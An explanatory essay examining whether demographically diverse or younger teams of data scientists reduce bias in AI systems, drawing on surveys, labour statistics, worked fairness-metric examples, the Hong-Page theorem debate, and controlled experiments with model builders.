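# Do diverse teams of data scientists, and younger ones, reduce bias in AI systems?

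## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Employers, hospitals and banks use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applicants, patients and borrowers. Some of these systems work worse for women, ethnic minorities or other groups. Since the late 2010s, many researchers and executives have attributed part of the problem to the people who build the systems, who are mostly men and, in the United States, seldom Black or Hispanic. They argue that a more diverse workforce would catch mistakes that a uniform one misses. Some people also expect younger data scientists to do better than older ones.

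Peter Wang (2020), in *How Gen Z Can Fix AI’s Ethics Problem*, wrote that data scientists of Generation Z, born from the late 1990s on, are "well suited to tackle bias in AI". Wang was then chief executive of Anaconda, a data-science software company, and took his main figures from its yearly survey. Of 1,592 people surveyed, 27% named social harm from bias in data and models as the biggest problem in AI, and 39% of respondents said their organisation had no plan to address it. Wang added that Gen Z was on track to be the most diverse and most educated generation in US history. In one survey, 77% thought it important to work for an organisation that shared their values, and in another, 74% wanted work to give them a purpose as well as a paycheck.

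The 27% and the 39% show that many people in the field saw a problem and that many employers were slow to act, but they don't support a conclusion about age. Anaconda's *2020 State of Data Science* (2020) surveyed about 2,360 people, recruited through social media and the company's email list, so they are not a random sample of the profession. The 39% comes from a smaller group of 1,216. Only 9% of participants belonged to Gen Z, and Anaconda did not split the answers on bias by age, so the results can't show whether younger people worried about bias more than older people did. Only 18% of the students said they were learning AI ethics, which gives some reason to doubt the hope placed in new graduates.

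A year later, Anaconda (2021) reported that 31% ranked bias first and that the share with no plan had fallen to 30%. But the share whose organisation had a solution had also fallen, from 15% to 10%. This looks more like a change in who answered the survey than a trend.

The polls about values and purpose measure what young people want from an employer. Wanting ethical work gives them some reason to look for bias but does not teach them how to find it. Wang also made the claim conditional on early-career data scientists being able to voice concerns freely and knowing that their department and the company's leaders will back them.

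The broader claim about diversity is a little older. West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019), in *Discriminating Systems*, a literature review from the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued that discrimination in the AI workforce and bias in AI systems are "two versions of the same problem", and that neither can be fixed on its own. They cited cases such as image software that mislabels Black faces, along with staffing figures of the time, which showed that women were 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. The same groups do lose out in both the workforce and the systems, which fits the claim. But a common cause could also explain this pattern, since a society that treats a group badly can produce both a workforce that excludes the group and data that count against it. In that case, hiring more people from the group would correct the workforce but might not change the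 data.

In *No computation without representation*, Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020) reviewed published cases of bias and identified where they thought more diverse designers would have helped. One case was commercial face-analysis software that performed poorly on women and on people with dark skin because the images used to develop it included too few of either. They also looked at who studies such problems. In 57 experiments from two 2019 conferences on fairness and AI ethics, 44 concerned race or gender, while 77.7% of computer science students in North American doctoral programmes were men and only 2.0% of enrolled students were Black. These arguments were all made after the event, and nobody reran the projects with a different team.

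### Where people make choices

A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases, called training data, and then applies to new ones. Much of the process is automatic, but people guide it throughout. Here, "model builder" means anyone whose choices shape the model before release, whether a data scientist, engineer, designer, tester or manager.

When a firm wants software to screen job applicants, the builders first decide which problem to solve. They could rank the people who apply, or they could ask why good candidates don't apply. Next they choose a target variable, the quantity that the model will predict. No database directly records who is a good employee, so they pick a stand-in, perhaps the rating that a manager gave each past recruit after a year. If prejudiced managers gave lower ratings to mothers who worked part time, the model will learn to reproduce that prejudice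 and will look accurate when tested against those ratings.

The builders then choose the data, deciding which past recruits to include and how to treat missing or odd records. They also choose the features, which are the facts about each applicant that the model may use. Removing ethnicity from the features does little if the model can infer it from a postcode. After fitting the model, the builders test it. A single overall score can hide poor accuracy for a small group. For example, a model that is right for 92% of a large group and 70% of a small one will score about 90% if the small group is a tenth of the total. Finally, when the model is released, someone decides how high a score an applicant needs, who sees the score, and whether anyone keeps checking the results.

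Participants in Anaconda's 2020 survey reported spending 45% of their time loading and cleaning data and only 12% training and scoring models. Most of the hours, and so many of the small decisions, come before there is a model. Because people choose the data, it is hard to separate biased programmers from biased data as causes of bias. Kuhlman and colleagues distinguish unrepresentative data from a badly chosen objective. A model trained on data that represents every group properly can still be unfair if its builders gave it the wrong objective. Collecting more data helps only when the data is unrepresentative.

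### A worked example of a fairness failure

A fairness failure occurs when an AI system treats or serves some group of people worse without good reason. Suppose the firm's model screens 400 applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and assume for now that everyone agrees on who is qualified. The last column of the table shows group B after a repair explained below.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after repair |
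|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Selected and qualified | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 17% | 10% | 17% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 67% | 50% | 50% |

One common test compares selection rates. Kuhlman and colleagues give it under the name of statistical parity and write the bias as

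|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|

where Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects the person and A marks the person's group. Here the gap is 0.30 − 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Another test looks only at qualified people and asks what share of them the model picks: 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Group B does worse on both counts, and the second is the harder to excuse, because a qualified applicant from group B has a much poorer chance than an equally qualified applicant from group A.

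The two measures agree so far, but they diverge once the builders try to fix the model, because 40% of group A is qualified and only 25% of group B is. A perfect model would select all 80 qualified people in group A and all 50 in group B. Qualified people in both groups would be treated the same, but the selection rates would be 40% for group A and 25% for group B.

The same thing happens with imperfect models. In the last column of the table the builders have equalised the model's errors, so that it picks half of the qualified and a sixth of the unqualified in either group. The selection rates still differ, at 30% and 25%. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. Write q for the share of a group that is qualified, t for the share of qualified people selected and f for the share of unqualified people selected. The selection rate is then

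s = q·t + (1 − q)·f

If q differs between the groups but t and f are the same, s can match only when t equals f. A model with t equal to f picks qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is useless as a screen.

The firm could still make both headline measures equal across the groups by selecting 60 people from group B, 25 of them qualified and 35 not. But this would shift the unfairness to other measures. The firm would select 23% of group B's unqualified applicants, against 17% of group A's, and only 42% of those selected from group B could do the job, against 67% from group A. Researchers sort most proposed fairness measures into three families, which Kuhlman and colleagues list as independence (selection does not depend on group), separation (error rates do not depend on group) and sufficiency (a given score means the same thing in every group). Without this change, the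 repaired model meets separation but fails independence and sufficiency.

A finding that one team built a "fairer" model than another therefore means little until one knows how fairness was measured. Its meaning also depends on how the firm decides who is "qualified". If that label comes from managers who underrated group B, the true number of qualified people in group B may be 70, and no calculation on the firm's own records will reveal it. Kuhlman and colleagues make this point about what they call structural inequality. Even a statistical parity gap of zero can leave an injustice in place when an unrecorded factor, such as doctors' distrust of certain patients who ask for pain relief, has shaped the outcomes. Finding that factor takes knowledge from outside the dataset.

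### What "diverse" can mean

Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, complain that articles calling for diversity in AI often don't define it. The term is ambiguous in two ways. The first is which trait people differ in. Demographic diversity is variety within a team in traits such as gender, ethnicity, age, disability or sexual orientation. Value diversity is variety in beliefs, goals and guiding principles, and informational diversity is variety in training, knowledge and work experience. These can occur together, but a team of men and women from six countries who all took the same degree and want the same things is demographically diverse and has little value or informational diversity.

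Wang's article does not separate demographic diversity from value diversity. Gen Z's ethnic mix is demographic. Its members also want ethical work, but if the whole generation shares that conviction, hiring them adds value diversity to a team only if the older members lack it. A team made up entirely of idealistic 23-year-olds would vary very little in age or values. If such a team did build fairer models, the cause would be its members' shared values rather than diversity.

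The other ambiguity is in the standard for calling a group diverse. In *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) distinguish three concepts that apply to any trait. Egalitarian diversity is greater the more evenly a group's members are spread across the categories. Representative diversity (Stinson and Vlaad write "representational") is greater the more closely the group's make-up matches some reference population. Normic diversity is greater the more the group's members depart from whatever category people treat as the norm. Their example is a Sikh festival in Vancouver in 2017. The crowd was not diverse in the egalitarian sense, since nearly everyone belonged to one religion. It was diverse in the normic sense, since most of those present, unlike most Canadians, were not Christians. It could count as representative if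 the Sikh sects of North America were there in proportion.

Stinson and Vlaad apply this to the complaint that AI employs too few women, where the target share depends on the kind of diversity sought. Egalitarian diversity would require 50%. Normic diversity, if men are taken as the norm, would have to mean 100%, though Stinson and Vlaad know of no programme that aims for this. Representational diversity would require 52% if the reference is the general population, or 37% if it is the highest share that women have ever held among computer science graduates.

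The concept of diversity a study measures also limits what the study can prove. Evidence that mixed teams of men and women outperform single-gender teams concerns egalitarian diversity, so it would not support choosing an all-female team, even though such a team scores highest on the normic scale. Steel and colleagues warn against using empirical results about one concept of diversity to draw conclusions about another.

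### Who builds AI systems now

Women made up 26% of new hires into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new hires in other jobs, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). CIO Dive, covering the same research, reports lower shares in senior roles, with women making up 20% of those hired as head of AI and holding 13% of executive AI posts at AI companies across 27 countries.

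Other published figures are higher because they count different people. WomenTech Network cites an estimate from Stanford University's yearly AI Index that women were 34.3% of American AI professionals on LinkedIn in 2025. That estimate covers everyone in the field, while the 26% covers only people who entered AI jobs that year, so the difference alone does not show that women's share is falling. Both figures are based on LinkedIn profiles, so they exclude people who don't have one.

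The best source for ethnicity and age is the US government's household survey, which covers computing as a whole. The table combines two sets of 2025 averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics: *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* and, for the comparison column, *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries*. Hispanic people may be of any race, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

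| | All non-farm workers | Computer and mathematical jobs | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 62.2% | 51.9% |
| Black | 12.9% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| Asian | 7.6% | 25.2% | 39.8% |
| Hispanic | 19.9% | 8.7% | 6.1% |

As with the festival, whether software development is "diverse" depends on how diversity is measured. If the measure is the share of workers who aren't white, software development is more diverse than the American workforce. But it matches the makeup of that workforce poorly, since Black people's share of its jobs is less than half their share elsewhere, and Hispanic people's is less than a third.

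According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women hold 27.5% of computer and mathematical jobs and 20.3% of software developer jobs, but 50.6% of jobs in software testing, a much smaller occupation. The testing figure matters for a claim about who catches mistakes, because testers are model builders too. The Bureau does not list data scientists separately. It may count many of them in a catch-all category, "other mathematical science occupations", where women hold 41.8% of jobs.

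Computing workers are only slightly younger than the workforce as a whole. The median age is 40.7 in computer and mathematical jobs and 38.6 among software developers, compared with 42.1 for all workers. People under 25 hold about 6% of computing jobs, half their share of all jobs. Computer and information systems managers, who often decide what happens when a junior colleague raises a concern, have a median age of 46.4. Data on some other traits is scarce. Stinson and Vlaad found none on how many disabled people or members of gender minorities work in AI.

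These numbers describe a labour market, but the claim is about teams, which are small. If five-person teams were formed at random from America's software developers, about a third would include no woman and about three quarters would include no Black member. Even if Black workers were as common among developers as they are in the whole economy, half of these teams would still have no Black member. Proportional hiring across the industry would therefore leave many teams without a member of any given minority, so it would not be enough if reducing bias depends on having someone from the affected group on each team.

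### The four steps from a person to a fix

A team's make-up can affect a model only indirectly. For a change in who is on the team to make the system fairer, someone must notice a problem, raise it, convince whoever can act on it, and see it fixed.

In the hiring example, noticing the problem means that someone breaks the results down by group and sees 50% for one group and 30% for another, or knows enough about the managers' ratings to distrust them. Most arguments for diversity are about this step. Raising the problem means telling colleagues who may have a deadline, which is riskier for a new recruit than for a senior colleague. Wang's condition about the backing of leaders applies to this step and the next, when a manager has to agree that the gap is a fault and that fixing it is worth a delay.

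Because each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team notices 40% of its fairness failures and that each of the three later steps succeeds half the time. The team would then fix 5% of the failures. A more observant team that notices 60% would fix 7.5%. The original team would fix 9% if its manager accepted 90% of concerns instead of 50%. The real values are unknown and surely vary from firm to firm, but a study that measures only noticing can overstate how much a change of personnel would help the people affected by the system.

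Fixing bias is a technical problem as much as a matter of will. Suppose the manager agrees that group B's selection rate is too low, and the builders respond by admitting 30 of its rejected applicants at random. The selection rates now match at 30%, but only about six of the 30 added applicants will be qualified. The patched model therefore selects about 42% of group B's qualified applicants, against 50% of group A's.

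## Why a mixed team might catch more bias, and when it would not

A team can fix a fault in a model only after someone notices it. The theoretical arguments for mixed teams are meant to explain why different people would notice different faults, or would deal better with the ones they notice. Each argument depends on its own kind of difference between people.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, sort the ways diversity might help a team into two pathways. On the cognitive pathway, team members know different things or think in different ways, so they can cover each other's gaps. On what they call the information elaboration pathway, a mixed group shares and checks its information better than a uniform one, even if its members know much the same things. They argue that anyone who claims a benefit from diversity should name the pathway,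 because vague calls for diversity can lead to initiatives that don't change the technology.

### Lived experience

In 2017 a video spread on Twitter that showed an automatic soap dispenser working for a white man but not for a Black man until he held a white paper towel under the sensor. Stinson and Vlaad read the replies, and found that some people thought a company with dark-skinned employees would have caught the fault before selling the machine. Others answered that anyone who knew to test on a range of skin tones could have caught it.

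A mixed team might catch more bias because engineers often try out a program on themselves first. Stinson and Vlaad looked up the three most cited papers on face recognition and found the authors' own faces among the test images in all three. If a team's members look alike, this habit will give them test images that look alike too.

The sceptics are right about soap dispensers, though. Once engineers know that light sensors can fail on dark skin, they can test for that fault without a dark-skinned colleague on the team. But somebody has to discover the fault first, and the sceptics don't explain how people find faults that nobody yet knows to test for.

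Standpoint theory, from feminist philosophy of science, offers an explanation. People whom an institution treats badly run into failures that those it serves well may never notice, and so can come to understand the institution better. Standpoint theorists hold that a person develops this understanding, or standpoint, by reflecting on experience rather than automatically, and Stinson and Vlaad treat it as a form of expertise. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga add that belonging to a marginalised group makes such insight more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and that research has to establish whether it helps with a particular question.

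One health-care algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because they had poorer access to care, so less was spent on them. Someone who has struggled to get a doctor's appointment may see at once that low spending doesn't necessarily mean good health, but so might a researcher of any background who studies access to care.

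Stinson and Vlaad see little merit in the simpler idea that each group should have a representative on the team to look out for its interests. Most AI systems don't sense human bodies, so the link between a builder's identity and a fault is seldom as direct as it was with the soap dispenser. There are also too many groups to represent. A start-up may have too few employees to cover even the groups that civil rights law protects, and it generally can't employ children. Racism takes different forms for Black men and Black women, so one Black colleague can't represent both. A representative with no allies or power may also serve mainly to deflect criticism, or may not know the group's concerns.

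They propose instead what they call emergent expertise, knowledge that a network of people reaches together and none could have reached alone. Some members must have technical expertise, some expertise from lived experience, and some a measure of both, and they must all talk to one another. One of their examples is AIDS research in the late 1980s. Gay activists knew how the disease was spreading in their communities, and they learned enough medical vocabulary to argue with doctors. Together, the activists and doctors developed a more pragmatic kind of drug trial, which put wide access to treatment ahead of tightly controlled variables.

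Body scanners at American airports are a more complicated case than the soap dispenser. Before a traveller steps in, an officer presses a pink or a blue button based on the sex they take the traveller to be. The machine compares the traveller's body with a female or a male template and raises an alert where it detects flesh that the template doesn't have. Many trans people set off an alert with either button, and a pat-down usually follows. Testing the machine on more people would reveal this problem but not fix it, because the problem comes from the decision to use two templates. Trans travellers discovered the pattern by comparing experiences. To explain it, they also had to learn about the buttons, which airport staff knew about and most passengers didn't.

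These cases are good evidence that a system's designers can lack knowledge that other people have. They are weaker evidence about whom to hire, because the trans travellers and the AIDS activists were outsiders, and a firm might gain as much by consulting such people as by employing them. The better argument for hiring is that a complaint from outside has no effect unless someone inside understands it, so some people must have both kinds of expertise.

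If mixed teams catch more bias because of their members' lived experience, hiring in proportion to the population is probably the wrong target. Stinson and Vlaad point out that proportional hiring can keep adding people from large groups whose experience the team already has. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that in public deliberation about software that predicts reoffending, justice can require giving Black, Latino and Indigenous communities more seats than their share of the population, because the criminal justice system has harmed them disproportionately. This is normic diversity, meaning diversity measured by departure from the dominant group.

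### Averaging out errors

A second argument needs no special insight from anyone. Suppose that two builders each make a model that scores job applicants out of 100, and that the firm uses the average of the two scores. Each model's random error has a standard deviation (a typical size) of σ, and the correlation between the two errors is ρ. A correlation of 1 means that the models always err together, and 0 means that their errors are unrelated. The sum of the two errors has a variance of 2σ² + 2ρσ², and halving the sum divides the variance by four, so the variance of the average is

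σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

With σ = 10, the standard deviation of the two models' average is 8.9 points if ρ is 0.6 and 7.7 points if ρ is 0.2. If ρ stays at 0.6, the firm cannot get the standard deviation below 7.7 points, no matter how many models it averages.

In *Making the Difference*, a business case for diversity, Page argues on similar grounds that a group of people with varied tools can predict better than a group whose members are individually more able. Demographic diversity can bring this benefit only if builders from different demographic groups make different errors, which experiments with engineers can measure.

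Averaging models does not remove an error they share. If both models underrate women by 5 points, so does their average. Averaging can even widen the gap in pass rates. Suppose a man and a woman both deserve a score of 72, the pass mark is 70, and the random errors follow a bell curve. A single model passes the man 58% of the time and the woman 38% of the time. The average of two models with a correlation of 0.2 passes him 60% of the time and her 35%. The average is more accurate, but the gap grows from 20 to 25 percentage points because the random errors that sometimes lifted her over the pass mark are now smaller.

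Averaging two builders' models helps women only if the builders' biases differ. If one model underrates women by 5 points and the other overrates them by 1, the average underrates them by 2. A team with varied beliefs might produce such a pair. But when the bias comes from the training data, such as prejudiced managers' ratings of past recruits, every model trained on those ratings inherits it, whatever its builder's gender or age.

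### Noticing a fault and being heard

A team that builds one model together has nothing to average. It can only hope that somebody on the team will object to a fault. If reviewer i has a chance pᵢ of noticing the fault, and the reviewers notice independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ stands for the product over all the reviewers. Take four reviewers who each have a chance of 0.1. All four miss the fault with a chance of 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so the team notices it with a chance of 0.34. Now replace one of them with someone who has a chance of 0.6, perhaps because the fault affects people like them. The team's chance rises to 0.71.

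As before, the chances of the later steps multiply. Here those steps are raising the problem and acting on it. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Someone notices | Noticed, raised and acted on, if each later step has a chance of 0.5 | The same, if each later step has a chance of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers at 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Three at 0.1 and one at 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

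Adding the new reviewer doubles the firm's chance of acting on the fault, but improving the odds at the later steps again helps more, raising that chance to 0.28 with the original team.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because reviewers with the same training and background probably miss the same things. If the four original reviewers had identical blind spots, the team's chance of noticing would be 0.1, the same as for one reviewer. Replacing one of them with a newcomer who had a 0.6 chance of noticing and unrelated blind spots would raise it to 0.64, a larger gain than in the table. But if the reviewers are independent and colleagues ignore the newcomer altogether, the three remaining reviewers have only a 0.27 chance of noticing, which is lower than before the change.

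The information elaboration pathway concerns whether people speak up, which depends partly on who else is in the room. In the research Fazelpour and De-Arteaga review, members of a uniform group tend to assume that people who resemble them already know what they know, so they leave things unsaid. They also feel pressure to agree, resent dissent from one of their own, and accept one another's claims too readily. Visible differences weaken these habits. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite work by Phillips and colleagues in which mixed groups did better on objective measures, such as the correctness of their solutions, but felt more discomfort and more uncertainty about the task.

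On this account, the newcomer does not need to have special knowledge of bias or belong to the group that the model harms. A reasonably even mix of people would be enough, whereas the argument from lived experience depends on hiring particular people. A firm that hires for one of these reasons may therefore get little of the other benefit.

The discomfort can matter more in a lasting team than in a laboratory. Members of the dominant group may respond by shutting others out or giving their work less credit. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite Hofstra and colleagues' analysis of three decades of American doctoral dissertations. In that analysis, students from underrepresented groups were more likely than others to produce innovative work, but their new ideas received less recognition and were less likely to lead to academic jobs.

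Meta-analyses have found that the overall effect of diversity on team performance ranges from positive to slightly negative. Diverse teams perform better when members share power fairly evenly and when leaders support colleagues from marginalised groups. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn that adding people from these groups to a team without such support may amount to "setting up these individuals for failure".

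Diversity also helps less with simple or prescribed tasks than with complex ones that call for new ideas. A data scientist who is given the target variable, the dataset and the measure of success has few choices left to make. By this reasoning, a mixed group should help most at the start of a project, when people decide what the model is for and what it will predict.

### Diversity against ability

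Some advocates make the stronger claim that a varied team can beat a team of the ablest individuals. They usually cite Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In the paper's model, each possible solution to a problem has a value. An "agent", which is a search rule rather than a person, starts at one solution and moves to better ones until it can find no improvement. As Steel and colleagues explain, agents in a team take turns. When one is stuck, another tries to improve on the solution, and the search ends when none can.

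The computer experiment that made the claim famous had 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle. Each agent was a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. An agent with the list (3, 11, 7) looks three places ahead and moves there if that solution has a higher value, then tries 11 places ahead, then 7, and so on in rotation until three checks in a row fail. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such agents. Hong and Page took the ten that did best on their own and compared them, as a team, with ten drawn at random. The random team did better, they argue, because the best agents tend to be alike and so get stuck in the same places.

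They also proved a theorem, which rests on these conditions:

- An agent never moves to a worse solution, and running the same agent twice in a row gains nothing.
- No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one agent can find an improvement.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, a random team will beat a team of the best performers of the same size, provided the pool of agents is large enough and is drawn at random with copies allowed.

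The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem's conditions already contain its conclusion. She illustrates the proof with six distinct agents. Fifty random draws from the six will almost certainly include every agent, and by the third condition a team with every agent can't get stuck before reaching the best solution. But the best fifty of 10,000 draws will all be copies of the single best agent, which sometimes gets stuck. Real job applicants aren't identical copies of one another, so the theorem has no bearing on hiring. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value.

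Thompson also criticized the computer experiment. She reproduced the result but credited it to randomness, which often improves search methods. When she assembled teams with the highest possible diversity score, all of them did worse than the median random team. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf says he thinks later papers by Kuehn and Singer have answered this point. The score Thompson took from the original paper compares two lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same steps. Singer instead measured how much of the range of possible search rules a team's members cover between them. Stinson and Vlaad report that teams chosen this way beat random ones.

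This reply defends the experiment but not the theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) repeats the criticism that the theorem states a simple fact in needlessly complicated mathematics, and offers a counter-theorem in which ability beats diversity. Researchers have also varied the experiment. Duijf argues that the "best" agents in the original were not really experts, because doing well on one problem did not mean doing well on the next. In simulations with proper experts, diverse groups did better than expert groups when the pool of available methods was wide enough. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

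The result still supports something close to the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson's modest reading, that choosing the best individuals is not always the best way to choose a team. Even this needs some care when applied to biased models. The search rules in the experiment have no gender or ethnicity, so a further argument must connect those traits with ways of solving problems. The third condition assumes that for every fault, someone available can find a remedy, which is untrue of a bias that no one can detect in the firm's records. The agents also all agree on which solutions are better, but model builders may not, since a change that equalises error rates between groups can make scores mean different things for each group. A team whose members have different values could end up arguing about the goal.

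Duijf points out another limit. The experiment concerns a search among thousands of options, but many decisions have only two possible answers. "Does this model treat women unfairly?" is such a question, at least once a team has settled on a measure of fairness. In the model that Duijf built for these cases, each agent consults a fixed number of sources, and each source has its own probability of pointing to the right answer. An agent goes with the majority of its sources, and its expertise is the probability that the majority is right. If A and B are the sets of sources that two agents use, their diversity is

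Δ(A, B) = |A ∖ B| / |A|

or the share of the first agent's sources that the other doesn't use. A team's diversity is the average over all its pairs. Its members may report only their opinions, or they may lay out the evidence behind them.

An invented example shows how diversity and expertise trade off. Suppose three experts all rely on the same three sources, each of which is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. (Duijf's teams contain no exact duplicates, but this simplifies the arithmetic.) Each expert is right 78% of the time, and so is the team, because its members all have the same evidence. Suppose three weaker reviewers each use three different sources, nine in all, and each source is right 65% of the time. Each reviewer alone is right only 72% of the time, but the team is right 81% of the time if they vote on their opinions and 83% if they pool all nine pieces of evidence.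 If the nine sources are right only 60% of the time, however, pooling the evidence makes the team right 73% of the time, which is worse than the experts' 78%.

Variety helps when the additional sources of information are nearly as good as the experts' own and their errors are independent. If nine reviewers all base their notes on the same flawed dataset, those notes amount to one source. Pooling evidence also uses more of what each person knows than a vote does, which is a reason to have people explain their reasoning in a fairness review.

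### How sharing information can create bias

Sharing also has a drawback when people are still gathering evidence. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, had 2,000 online participants play hiring managers in teams of ten. In each of 50 rounds, every manager chose one of ten groups of applicants to hire from and learned whether the hire succeeded. Successful hires raised the manager's pay. Only the colour of an icon distinguished the groups, so participants had no existing prejudice to apply. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw the whole team's.

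When one group was the most productive, managers who shared results found it sooner and earned 17% more. When all ten groups were equally productive, sharing did not raise earnings, but teams still concentrated their hiring. In over 78% of the trials with sharing, a single group received more than half of the final round's hires.

The same thing happened with simulated managers who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability and so made no reasoning errors. When they worked alone, each group received about 10% of the hires. When they shared results, a few groups together received more than half of the hires and others received less than 1%. Managers played by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, gave about 80% of their hires to one group.

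The cause is early luck. Suppose each of the ten groups has had three hires, and hires from every group succeed half the time. There is a 74% chance that at least one group has a perfect record. Managers who work alone see different lucky streaks and favour different groups, so the hires spread out. Managers who share their results all see the same streak and favour the same group. They stop hiring from groups that had a bad start, so they never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

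A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, added hiring professionals. Kommersant's *Предвзятость при коллективном найме* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the version in the journal PNAS Nexus, describes results for 400 people with recruiting experience or training in a related field. They chose interns from ten universities, two of which were equally good and better than the rest. They chose better when they shared information, with 82.4% of hires coming from those two universities, compared with 56% without sharing. But with sharing, 69.6% of all hires came from one of the two and only 12.8% from the other.

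The experiments show that a group can treat equally good applicants very unequally even when none of its members began with a prejudice. There is no obvious reason why a different mix of unprejudiced people would avoid this, but the experiments did not compare mixed teams with uniform ones, so they can't show which would be fairer. In the simulations, Gao and Bai reduced the unequal treatment, but did not eliminate it, by making the managers explore more or start with more optimistic beliefs about every group.

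A team of model builders could make the same mistake if it shares early test results and drops all but one data source. Similarly, the reviewers in the detection formula lose their independence if the first person to speak directs everyone's attention to the same part of the model. Gao and Bai recommend arranging who shares what with whom so that useful information spreads while people keep some independence. In a fairness review, each reviewer might examine the model and write down any concerns before the team meets to compare them.

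## Controlled experiments with model builders

A firm usually builds a system once, so nobody can see what a different team would have built. Researchers can get round this by giving the same job to many people. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 engineers each build a model. They measured how biased the models were, and whether engineers from the same demographic group made the same mistakes. They wanted to compare two possible sources of biased predictions, the programmers and the training data.

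### The maths-score experiment

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of facts that appear in a job application, and then ran it on 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The scores came from an OECD survey of adult skills. The researchers had a real test score for everyone, so they could tell when a program underrated somebody. A firm that studies its own hiring software knows only how the people it hired turned out.

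About 80% of the engineers were students at a machine-learning bootcamp run by a large research university, who did the task as part of their graded homework. The students averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The others were 60 freelancers from an online platform, who averaged 3.9 years of experience. (Cowgill and colleagues call them 20% of the sample, although 60 is 15% of 400.) Across the whole sample, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% white, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

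The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Biased sample | The reminder, plus a short jargon-free paper on how to correct a biased sample |

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, described the biased sample as a "dataset of convenience" that matched stereotypes about who is good at maths. Suppose, for example, that half of all women score 70 on a test and half score 50, so that women average 60. If the sample includes all the low scorers but only half of the high scorers, its women average about 57. A program that fits this sample accurately will underrate women by about 3 points, even if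 its programmer has no prejudice.

The guidance paper explained methods for correcting this kind of damage. One is to give more weight to the kinds of people the sample has too few of. In the example, counting each high-scoring woman twice brings the average back to 60. Another is to generate artificial cases of the kinds that are too rare in the data. Both methods require the engineer to work out who is missing, which may not be clear from the sample itself.

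Within each of the four groups, the researchers also varied the rewards. They gave students one of two accuracy thresholds for passing the assignment, and one of two amounts of extra credit for exceeding it. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses based on accuracy.

The researchers measured bias in two ways. They compared the predictions with the true scores, and they had the programs score candidates who were identical except for their listed gender. If a program predicts 62 for the man and 58 for the woman, the 4-point difference can only come from gender. The second method can't detect indirect bias. A program that ignores the gender field will give both candidates the same score, but it may still underrate women if it lowers scores for years spent outside paid work.

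### Better data and harder work

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. About two thirds of that benefit came from the data itself, and the rest came from the engineers spending more hours on the task and responding more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good, so people have more reason to put it in. An employer who pays for better data may therefore also get more careful work, while a bonus for accuracy may achieve little if the data is poor.

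The finding that data mattered most depends partly on how badly the researchers chose to skew the sample. With a milder skew, data would have explained less of the bias. They also studied only one kind of flaw, an unrepresentative sample. The test scores were sound, unlike the prejudiced managers' ratings in the hiring example, so the engineers didn't have to question them.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed little bias on an implicit association test wrote less biased code. The test timed how quickly engineers sorted words about gender and careers into categories. Psychologists read slower sorting of unexpected pairings as a sign of an unconscious stereotype.

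Finding "no evidence" of a difference means little if the experiment was too small to detect one. Cowgill and colleagues published their results in a four-page summary without effect sizes or margins of error, but the numbers of engineers allow a rough estimate of how large a difference the experiment could detect. With about 116 women and 284 men, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small. With about 20 Black or Latino engineers, the gap would have to be more than twice as large for the same chance of detection. The experiment is therefore good evidence that women's models are not much less biased than men's, at least on this task, but weak evidence about Black and Latino engineers.

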